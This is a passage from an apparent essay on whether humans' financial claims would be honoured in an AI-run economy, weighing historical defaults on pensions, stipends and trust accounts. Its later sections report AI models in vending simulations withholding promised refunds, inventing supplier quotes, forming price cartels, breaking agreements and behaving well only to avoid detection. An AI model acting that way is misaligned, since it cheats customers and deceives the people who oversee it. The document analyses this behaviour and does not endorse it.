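The payer could also cut pensions by changing the rules. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in 1960 that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. A pension that rises only with prices keeps its buying power but shrinks relative to a growing economy. If the payer raised the pension age by one year every year, nobody still below that age would ever qualify.

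### Taxes that fall on every claim

A payer could reduce the value of all these claims at once by taxing the income from them. Governments have done this to investors many times. Thomas and Worrall mention that Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

A tax can also target humans without naming them. Suppose humans are due 60 from their investments and AIs are due 40. A 50 percent tax on all investment income raises 30 from humans and 20 from AIs. If the payer spends the 50 on free computing power for AIs, AIs end up with 70 and humans with 30. The payer doesn't need a register of who is human, and humans can't avoid the loss by selling their bonds, because AI buyers would owe the same tax and offer less. The main opposition might come from AIs with large savings that did little work, since they would pay a lot of tax and use little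 computing power.

Such taxes could leave people unable to live on their financial claims, even if those claims were paid in full. A flat might have room for several hundred server racks, so its site could be worth far more to AIs than to the person living there. If AIs taxed land at the price its most productive user would pay, most people might have to leave their homes. AIs could also tax matter, including the carbon in people's bodies.

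People who are less worried point out that nobody has to produce anything to benefit from growth. Humans could hold broad share funds, or scarce commodities such as gold, and pay the tax out of the gains. That works only if their income keeps up with the tax. Suppose a household receives 30 a year from its investments, needs 10 to live, and pays a land tax of 15. If the income and the tax both grow by 30 percent a year, the household can always pay. If the income grows by only 20 percent a year while the tax grows by 30 percent, it runs short after eight years.

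They also think AIs would not impose such a tax for fear of being taxed next, at least if nobody knows who will be strongest later and if agents either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialization. People often leave alone small groups they could drive out, such as the Amish. Skeptics answer that this depends on how much AIs dislike risk and how specialized they are, neither of which anyone knows. If there were 8 trillion working AIs and 8 billion humans with nothing useful to do, skeptics would expect the AIs to find a way to coordinate on the tax.

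A land tax would probably alarm AIs less than an open seizure, because it would follow a general rule and AIs that used their land well could afford it. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so the tax would do little damage to production, and whoever imposed it would lose little. AIs that owned a lot of land would still object.

Much would depend on how the payer spent the tax revenue. If it divided the money equally among 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion humans, humans would get about 0.1 percent of it. If it exempted one modest home per person from the tax, homeowners could stay in their homes even if AIs would pay far more for the land. Renters would need more help, because AIs could outbid them for their homes even without a tax.

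## What happened to past claimants who were no longer needed?

Governments have often owed money to people they no longer needed, having promised it in return for things such as a signature, military service or land. Once a government had what it needed, it could weigh the cost of paying against the trouble that stopping would cause.

### The princes who signed away their states

When India became independent in August 1947, 562 princely states covered 48 percent of its territory and held 28 percent of its people. The new government needed them to join. *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen* (Vollmer 1975) describes how the minister in charge, Sardar Patel, used inducements and threats backed by the army. Rulers who joined kept their titles, tax exemptions and legal immunities, and 284 of them received a yearly payment called a privy purse.

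India's privy purses came to 58 million rupees a year, ranging from 2.6 million for the Maharaja of Mysore to 2,400 for the Raja of Dharkoti. Their size depended on each state's revenue, and the government capped all but six at a million rupees, according to Geographic Insights (2021). The constitution guaranteed them, free of tax, to the rulers and their successors. Another 278 minor rulers took ownership of land instead and lost it in later land reforms.

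For almost twenty years, the finance ministry paid the purses every quarter without controversy. But the princes had already given up their states, and India no longer needed their consent for anything. This is like Cole and Kehoe's space station example, where the incentive to cooperate disappears once the station is built.

The princes still had some influence over voters. Several joined an opposition party that defeated some of the ruling Congress party's candidates in 1967, and Geographic Insights suggests that this helped turn Prime Minister Indira Gandhi against the purses. In 1970 her government introduced a bill to abolish them, arguing that princely rank was "unrelated to any current functions and social purpose". The bill passed the lower house but got only 149 of the 150 votes it needed in the upper house. Within hours, the cabinet asked the president to withdraw his recognition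 of every ruler, which stopped the purses anyway. The princes sued. In December, nine of eleven Supreme Court judges held that the purses were property, and the court ordered the government to keep paying.

Gandhi then called an election. Congress needed friendly princes to win votes in many areas, so it didn't mention the purses during the campaign. After winning in a landslide, it amended the constitution in December 1971, by 381 votes to 6 in the lower house and 167 to 7 in the upper. The *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (The Gazette of India, 1971) extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations" connected with the purses. The Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993). One judge wrote that the state could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest, even if this undid "a just quid pro quo".

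The government afterwards offered each former ruler a single payment, which it refused to call compensation. In the upper house debate on Rajya Sabha's *The Rulers of Indian States (Abolition of Privileges) Bill, 1972* (1972), members put the total at 107.5 million rupees, less than two years of purses at the original rate. If the purses would otherwise have continued forever, they were worth 1,160 million rupees at 5 percent interest, so the princes received about 9 percent of their value. The true share may have been a little higher, since the yearly cost of the purses had been falling. Smaller princes received proportionally more, and each ruler kept a lifetime tax exemption on one palace and the family jewels.

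The privy purses cost India very little. One member of the Rajya Sabha (1968) said they took about 0.01 percent of the national budget. The true share was probably about ten times that, but even 0.1 percent is tiny. The Congress party ended the purses anyway, and it gained more from ending a visible privilege than from the money it saved. Growth may make human bonds equally cheap for an AI payer to honor, but the Indian case suggests that a low cost would not be enough to protect them.

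Opponents of abolition also made the precedent argument. They asked who would trust a state that broke its constitutional promises, and one warned that India would lose what remained of its international reputation. The majority voted for abolition anyway. Other property owners had reason to worry. Days earlier, parliament had passed an amendment that weakened the courts' power to review compensation for seized property, and in 1978 it removed property from the list of fundamental rights.

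### Japan's samurai get bonds

Japan's samurai lost their claims much sooner after losing their function. Under the shoguns, who ruled until 1868, lords paid samurai hereditary stipends in rice for military service. In 1871 the new Meiji government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends, which took up roughly a third of its spending. Two years later it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a hereditary warrior class.

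The government began by taxing the stipends and offering cash and bonds to samurai who gave them up. In 1875 it switched the remaining stipends from rice to money, and in August 1876 it made everyone exchange them for bonds. About 310,000 people received bonds worth some 174 million yen, on terms that favored the poorest:

| Old yearly stipend | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
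|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **1,000 yen or more** | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25–38% |
| **100 to 1,000 yen** | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47–66% |
| **Under 100 yen** | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81–98% |

A former lord could lose three-quarters of his income, while the poorest samurai nominally lost almost nothing. But the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so bond interest that had replaced 98 percent of a stipend soon bought only about half as much rice. Many samurai sold their bonds. The stipends had been hereditary, but the government had paid off the last of the bonds by 1906.

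Unlike the Indian princes, the samurai could fight. In 1877 samurai from the southwestern domain of Satsuma rebelled, partly over their lost status and income. Putting down the revolt cost the government about 42 million yen, most of a year's revenue. But the government won, largely with the conscripts who had replaced the samurai, and did not improve the terms of the bonds.

The government also gave bondholders a reason to support it by letting them use the bonds as capital for new national banks. Former lords and samurai soon owned most of the banks' shares. Defaulting on the bonds then became more dangerous for the government, because a default would have ruined its own banking system.

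### The money held in trust for Native Americans

In treaties with the United States, Native American tribes gave up land in return for yearly payments, and the government got the land without having to fight for it. As tribes lost the ability to resist, the government had less reason to keep its promises. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the existing treaties on its own authority.

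The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into individual plots. The government held the plots in trust, leased them out for grazing, logging and drilling, and was supposed to pass the income on to their Native American owners through individual accounts. It never repudiated this debt. But it kept poor records, lost or destroyed many documents, and couldn't say how much it had collected or whom it had paid.

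In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the federal government for a full accounting of the money it held in trust for individual Native Americans. One federal judge found that the government had breached its duties as trustee, and another concluded in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible. The account holders asked for about $47 billion. The second judge awarded them $456 million, but an appeals court threw out that award.

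The two sides settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, roughly 3 percent of what they had asked for. Most of the rest was to buy scattered plots for the tribes. The first payments arrived in December 2012, 14 months after Cobell's death.

Nobody can say what share the account holders lost, because the US government, which owed them the money, also kept the records. An AI payer that kept the records could likewise underpay humans for decades without announcing a default, and it would probably be much better than the government at hiding it.

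### When do governments seize oil companies?

We can't learn from these three cases what makes a payer more likely to break its promise. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2006, using data that included years when governments left foreign oil companies alone. An earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002.

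Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions did little to restrain leaders. Both patterns held within individual countries over time, so they don't merely reflect permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela.

The three economists explain this with a self-enforcing contract. When prices are high, a government could raise taxes and leave the company in place, which would usually be better for both because foreign companies tend to produce oil more efficiently. But no outsider can enforce such a deal. Suppose keeping the company is worth 1,000 to the government in future revenue, and seizing its fields would bring in 700 at normal prices. The government then leaves the company alone. If the price briefly doubles, seizing the fields might bring in 1,400 while the future revenue from keeping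 the company hardly changes, so the government nationalizes.

This depends on the high price being temporary. In a boom that lasted decades, the gains from future cooperation could grow along with the gain from seizure, but only if the payer still expected to gain something from human shareholders.

A count of nationalizations also leaves out much of what investors lose. Venezuela's government took about 50 percent of oil profits between 1943 and 1958 and 94 percent in 1974, the year before it nationalized the industry, according to *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”*. The companies' share had fallen from about 50 percent to 6 before any seizure. This is an example of the obsolescing bargain, since the companies couldn't move their wells out of the country.

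### Did conquerors leave property alone?

Assadi uses older cases to argue that even conquerors seldom take everything. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands throughout colonial rule, and he told Filan that Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left.

Those rulers were useful to the British, however. In the decade before the rebellion of 1857, Britain annexed several princely states, including the large kingdom of Awadh. It largely stopped after the rebellion because many princes had stayed loyal and helped it survive. The historian Barbara Ramusack describes the relationship as one between patron and clients, in which the princes supplied troops, political support and cheap local government. Independent India did not need them in these ways, and they lost their power and later their privy purses. So British India is better evidence that payers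 look after useful claimants than that they respect property in general.

Assadi contrasts Andrew Jackson's seizure of Cherokee land with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and hand over the rest. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale. He thinks it was economically rational and working until white settlers and then Jackson wrecked it, though he says he isn't an expert on the period.

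Jefferson's own letters make his policy look less like an alternative to Jackson's. In 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay them. His administration had already promised Georgia that it would end Indian land titles there. Claudio Saunt's history of the expulsions, *Unworthy Republic* (2020), also casts doubt on Assadi's view that Jackson's policy was irrational. Planters wanted the land for cotton, and investors in New York financed them. The people who pushed for removal profited from it, even if it was costly for the country.

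The Cherokees had once been valuable allies, fighting alongside Jackson in 1814 against a faction of the Creeks. After the War of 1812, no European rival was left nearby for the tribes to side with, so the United States had less reason to keep them friendly. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes the same pattern around the Great Lakes, where accommodation lasted only while neither side could dictate to the other. This fits the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a weak party is safe as long as a stronger one needs it as an ally. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court in 1832, but the ruling didn't save them, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

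Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of clearly rational total expropriation. He says the colonists couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Henry Reynolds disputes this in *Fate of a Free People* (1995). After a war that killed more than 200 colonists, the envoy George Augustus Robinson persuaded the surviving bands to lay down their arms in the early 1830s, and the colony moved them to Flinders Island. In an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, survivors wrote that they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their part of it. If Reynolds is right, the colonists made a bargain and ignored it once the Tasmanians had disarmed.

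### The decline of the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares humans who own capital in an AI-run economy to Europe's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most capital and controlled most governments when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without anyone overthrowing them.

Landlords could charge a tenant farmer almost everything he produced beyond what he needed to live, because they knew what a field would yield. Millidge argues that they couldn't do the same to an industrialist, because they didn't know what a factory on their land would earn and they competed with one another for tenants.

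Britain's landowners lost their position slowly, and partly for political reasons. In 1873, about a century after industrialization began, fewer than 7,000 people still owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the collapse from the 1880s. Cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, and a much larger electorate supported taxes on inherited estates. In Ireland, after years of rent strikes, the government lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, who were paid but were not selling in an ordinary market.

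Landowners whose fields had coal under them or lay on the edge of London often did very well. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Human landowners might do equally well if they owned sites that AIs wanted and could still collect the rent.

Millidge adds that many aristocrats' descendants probably live better than their ancestors did, because medicine, travel and everyday comforts have improved. He expects something similar for humans. The aristocrats' fate is the mildest of the precedents, but it depended on courts that kept enforcing their remaining property rights.

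### Claimants who kept their money

Some governments kept paying for generations. The United States made its last Civil War pension payment in 2020, when Irene Triplett, a veteran's daughter who received $73.13 a month, died at 90. The government could have stopped long before then without any military risk, but Congress made the pensions more generous in 1890, and they soon took about two-fifths of federal revenue.

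Union veterans were numerous and well organized, and politicians wanted their votes. Confederate veterans got no federal pension. The Fourteenth Amendment protected the Union's war debts and pensions, and voided the Confederacy's debts. Triplett's father had served on both sides, and his Union service earned the pension.

Claims have also outlived the states that granted them. Assadi mentions that Spain turned Aztec royals into nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern. Spain also paid pensions to the emperor Moctezuma's heirs, and Mexico kept paying them after independence, until 1934. In India, the Peshwas, who led the Maratha Confederacy until the British defeated them in 1818, granted one family a cash allowance. *State of Mysore Vs. Anant Vinayak Patwardhan*, a 1974 Supreme Court of India judgment, records that a local ruler kept paying the allowance under a treaty with the East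 India Company, but later changed it from a hereditary grant to one for life. The family was still in court over it more than 150 years after the Peshwas' defeat.

Cases like these are easy to miss because paying on time doesn't cause rebellions or famous lawsuits. The purses, stipends and trust accounts are well known partly because they ended badly, so they probably make default look more common than it was.

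| Claimants | When the payer stopped needing them | When they lost the claim | What they got in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indian princes** | About 1949 | 1971 | About 9% of the remaining value |
| **Samurai** | 1873 | 1876 | Bonds paying 25–98% of the old income, before inflation |
| **Native American account holders** | Gradually, in the 1800s | Never formally | About 3% of what they asked for |
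| **Union veterans** | 1865 | Never | More than the original promise |

In the cases that ended badly, the payer rarely defaulted openly. It usually replaced the claim with a weaker one, such as a bond that inflation could erode, an account with no reliable records, or a payment it described as a favor.

The delay was worth a lot to the princes. At 5 percent interest, 22 years of purses are worth about two-thirds as much as purses that last forever. Counting the final payment, the princes received about 69 percent of their agreements' 1949 value. A 60-year-old living on human claims might not need them to last much longer than 22 years. But India took that long to end the purses partly because its politics moved slowly, and an AI payer could act much faster.

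The payers in all these cases were also human. Princes sat in India's parliament, Cobell could sue in a court that her debtor obeyed, and American voters in 1890 knew the veterans as fathers and neighbors. An AI payer that answered to no human court or electorate would not face these restraints, so the record may be too encouraging in this respect.

Some of the motives that hurt claimants were ones AIs might not share. Gandhi attacked the purses because inherited rank offended many voters in a poor country, and Assadi blames racism for much of what Jackson did. If AIs didn't resent a class of idle humans, they would be less likely than Congress to cancel a claim that cost almost nothing, but they could still want whatever was valuable, as the cotton planters did.

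## Would AIs pay because they were trained to?

The United States had nothing to fear from Irene Triplett, but its officials paid her every month because they routinely follow the law. An AI trained to keep promises, obey the law or care about humans might likewise honor human claims even if it could refuse them without consequences.

A trained disposition to pay doesn't need to be very strong while refusing still has some cost. In the running example, the claims are 50 a year. If refusing them would cost the payer 30 a year, it will pay as long as it is willing to give up at least 20 a year to keep its word. If humans later lost all their leverage, it would have to be willing to give up the full 50.

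If developers could make AIs' disposition to pay strong and reliable enough, it wouldn't matter whether AIs needed human loans, labor or land. If the disposition sometimes failed, whether humans got anything in those cases would depend on those needs.

What developers train AIs to value also matters. Suppose ten people share the 50, with 41 going to one and 1 to each of the others. An AI that kept promises would pay whatever their bonds specified, but it could stop their dividends, since companies seldom promise those. An AI that obeyed the law would pay all ten until a legislature changed it. An AI that cared equally about all ten might give each person 5. It would still be spending 50 on humans, but the largest owner would lose 36 and the other nine would gain 4 each.

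### Training AIs to hand over their wages

Assadi wants AIs to have a right to wages. Filan asked him why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep what it earned, and Assadi answers in his essay that companies would train AIs to want to repay what they had cost. He thinks this would reward alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, because "only aligned AIs would choose to give their money to their creators."

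Suppose an AI costs 100 to train and will earn 150 over its working life, ignoring interest. If the developer expects the AI to hand over either everything or nothing, building it makes sense only if the chance of being paid is at least two-thirds. Assadi told Filan that one could see his proposal as a pause on AI development that takes effect only if alignment is hard.

Filan said that companies already have a strong reason to align their AIs, since a rebellion would be terrifying. Assadi replied that a rebellion would threaten everyone, so the company that caused it would suffer only part of the harm. He recalled that after Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia, someone in the state legislature compared slavery to tiger farms, which may profit the owner but endanger the neighbors. Under Assadi's proposal, a company that trained its AI badly would lose its own money.

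Filan's main objection was that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could probably train it to do whatever else humans wanted, such as not robbing anyone. Humans then wouldn't need to give AIs property rights to keep themselves safe. Assadi agreed that there would be much less reason for his proposal if companies could be sure of training AIs this way forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks that values will drift as people and AIs build new models and copy some of them more than others. A model's values aren't stored separately from the rest of it, so they may change whenever the rest does. He wants a system of property rights in place to protect humans by the time values drift.

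Even a slow drift away from the disposition to pay would matter for a 30-year-old who expects a pension at 70. Suppose a new generation of AIs takes over every year, and each has a 99 percent chance of inheriting the disposition from the last. The chance that the disposition survives all 40 handovers is then 67 percent, and it drops to 13 percent if each generation's chance is 95 percent.

The drift might also tend to go against humans. An AI that gives away its wages has less to spend on copies of itself. Suppose AIs that give away their wages grow in number by 10 percent a year, and an equal number that keep theirs grow by 20 percent. After 25 years, the second group will be about nine times as large as the first. Human developers could prevent this, but only as long as they controlled which models were copied.

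Assadi's answer therefore leaves humans depending on AIs' incentives again. Once values had drifted, his case would rest on AIs fearing that if human property were taken, their own would be taken next. That fear would do little to protect humans while humans still owned most things, so they would be in the most danger if values drifted quickly.

He also suggested a compromise in which the law gives makers a share of what their AIs earn, and Filan found something like a 10 percent tax more plausible. But the makers would then be relying on whoever enforced the law rather than on their AIs' training.

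### Would a well-aligned AI keep the existing owners?

An AI may pay its maker but no one else, or it may care about everyone yet not pay current owners what they are due. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Most of the post assumes that AIs will have goals of their own, but it also argues that an AI well aligned with humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it gained power.

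The post names the blogger Scott Alexander as someone who may hold the view it attacks, and he replied in the comments. He had already accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that AI might make normal property relations meaningless. But he doubted that a well-aligned AI would redistribute everything, because he thought that building an AI that pursues the moral good is very hard and that companies have no reason to switch to that goal.

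Alexander thought it more likely that companies would succeed in making AI that follows its "spec", the document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave, as they are already trying to do. The spec would contain the sort of instructions you give a good remote worker, such as to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some corporate board. The new economy would then grow out of the present one, and money could keep its value. Rich and powerful people would want to preserve it, and nobody would have time to organize a revolution.

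Other commenters doubted that training produces this kind of obedience. One pointed out that models still cheat at programming tasks. Another replied that models mostly follow the spec and cheat at programming because training has rewarded them for it. A third doubted that training on a document written for chatbots would be enough to align a superintelligence. Alexander said he wasn't claiming that today's models are fully aligned. He argued that if humans survive, some alignment method will have worked, and the present one is as good a candidate as any. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

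Even an AI that obeyed its spec perfectly might not protect owners. A reply to Alexander on *On Owning Galaxies* points out that OpenAI's spec says its models should not act as enforcers of law or morality. An AI treasurer that followed this rule wouldn't steal from shareholders, but it might do nothing if another AI did. The post adds that an advanced AI could respect property rights to the letter and still persuade people to sign their property away.

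Obedience also gives power to whoever writes the spec. Alexander thought a chief executive would find it very hard to secretly turn a company's AIs to his own ends, since he would have to replace the alignment team and retrain every important model without anyone raising the alarm. A commenter asked whether it would be as hard for a whole company to align its AIs to itself at the expense of everyone else. Another observed that most shareholders would have no direct influence over the AIs' values.

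In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, which Alexander cites, a committee of technology executives and government officials controls the AIs. Investors become billionaires and trillionaires, but they always rank below the committee and are rich only because it allows them to be. If AIs are obedient, human financial claims depend on what the few people who command the AIs would lose by refusing to pay.

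Those people might have good reasons to redistribute. Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on capital, and *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, describes aggressive taxation of wealth as the central "nice" case of not respecting private property. An AI that obeyed the law would collect such a tax. Most people own so little that this could leave them better off than full payment of every claim.

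Alexander is probably right about what companies are trying to build, since few customers would buy an AI that might give their savings to someone who needed them more. But his argument supports existing financial claims only as long as the people in charge want to keep them.

### Promising refunds and keeping the money

Nobody seems to have trained an AI to hand over its wages, but researchers have tested whether AIs pay small debts to customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and deals with customers who demand refunds. Its score is its average final balance over five runs. The Japanese site TechFeed says each model starts with $500 and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

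Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It agreed to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered. The fan site Claude World reports that in its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices, and Inc. reports that Andon Labs found it had invented these quotes.

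The instruction to do whatever it took to maximize its balance probably doesn't fully explain why the model left refunds unpaid, because other models did pay. When Andon Labs compared Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also earned more in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete at the same location. Since the two models faced similar incentives, the difference in refunds probably came from their training. This is fairly good evidence that training can affect whether an AI pays small debts.

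It is harder to tell why a model behaves well than whether it does. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessor, and that the testers found no examples of the predecessor's deception. But Opus 4.8 seemed to behave better in order to avoid the consequences of misconduct, whereas an older model, Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. An AI that honored financial claims only to avoid consequences might stop once nobody could impose any.

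Claude Fable 5, released in June, was worse still. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It lied to a supplier about a competing offer. It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then proposed it to a rival later in the same run. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to.

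Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect each offense rather than how much harm it would do. If that is right, an AI with similar limits might never openly default but might quietly underpay people who couldn't check its records, as the US government did with Native American account holders.

In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that any given email from Fable 5 was also more than twice as likely to be used for coordination as one from Opus 4.8.

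In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the solo test. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models. It apparently stopped falsely promising refunds, partly by ignoring complaints. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also mentions invented supplier bids and broken agreements with rival agents.

In that month's Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Customers benefited from that broken promise, so promise-keeping among AIs isn't always good for humans.

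The AIs in these tests treated each other no more reliably than they treated customers. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) reports on older models playing simple games against each other over several rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner had defected once, even if the partner cooperated from then on. A payer that behaved this way might permanently stop honoring human claims after a single act of sabotage. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the vending tests show how much behavior can change from one model to the next.

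### From a vending machine to an economy

AIs have also run shops with real money, and some failed by being too generous. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. They told it to make a profit and let it search the web, talk to customers and change prices. Anthropic reported that employees talked it into discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. Futurism reported that in a later trial at a newspaper office, an AI with $1,000 to spend ran out of money.

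An AI's willingness to give things to whoever asks isn't evidence that it will honor claims. If an AI payer were this easy to persuade, it might give people who could talk to it money that it owed to people who couldn't.

The stakes in all these tests were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with a little over $14,000 in sales, few enough that staff could check almost every customer interaction by hand. The largest debts were simulated, and at least one model recognized this, so an AI that cheats a simulated customer might still treat a real one honestly. Refunding a chocolate bar also costs an AI almost nothing, whereas honoring human claims in the running example costs the payer 5 percent of everything the economy produces.

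Larger trials are under way. Andon Labs' founders described Luna on the podcast Latent Space as a physical store that an AI runs, with human employees and a three-year lease. Luna has to pay real wages and rent. But the landlord and the employees can go to court, and Andon Labs can turn the AI off, so even if the AI always paid, we would learn little about whether it would pay when nobody could make it.

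Humans would have to give up the power to enforce their claims to fully test whether training alone makes AIs pay. They could simulate giving up that power, but an AI that recognized the simulation might behave differently in it. An AI that meant to default later would also have good reason to pay everyone on time until then.
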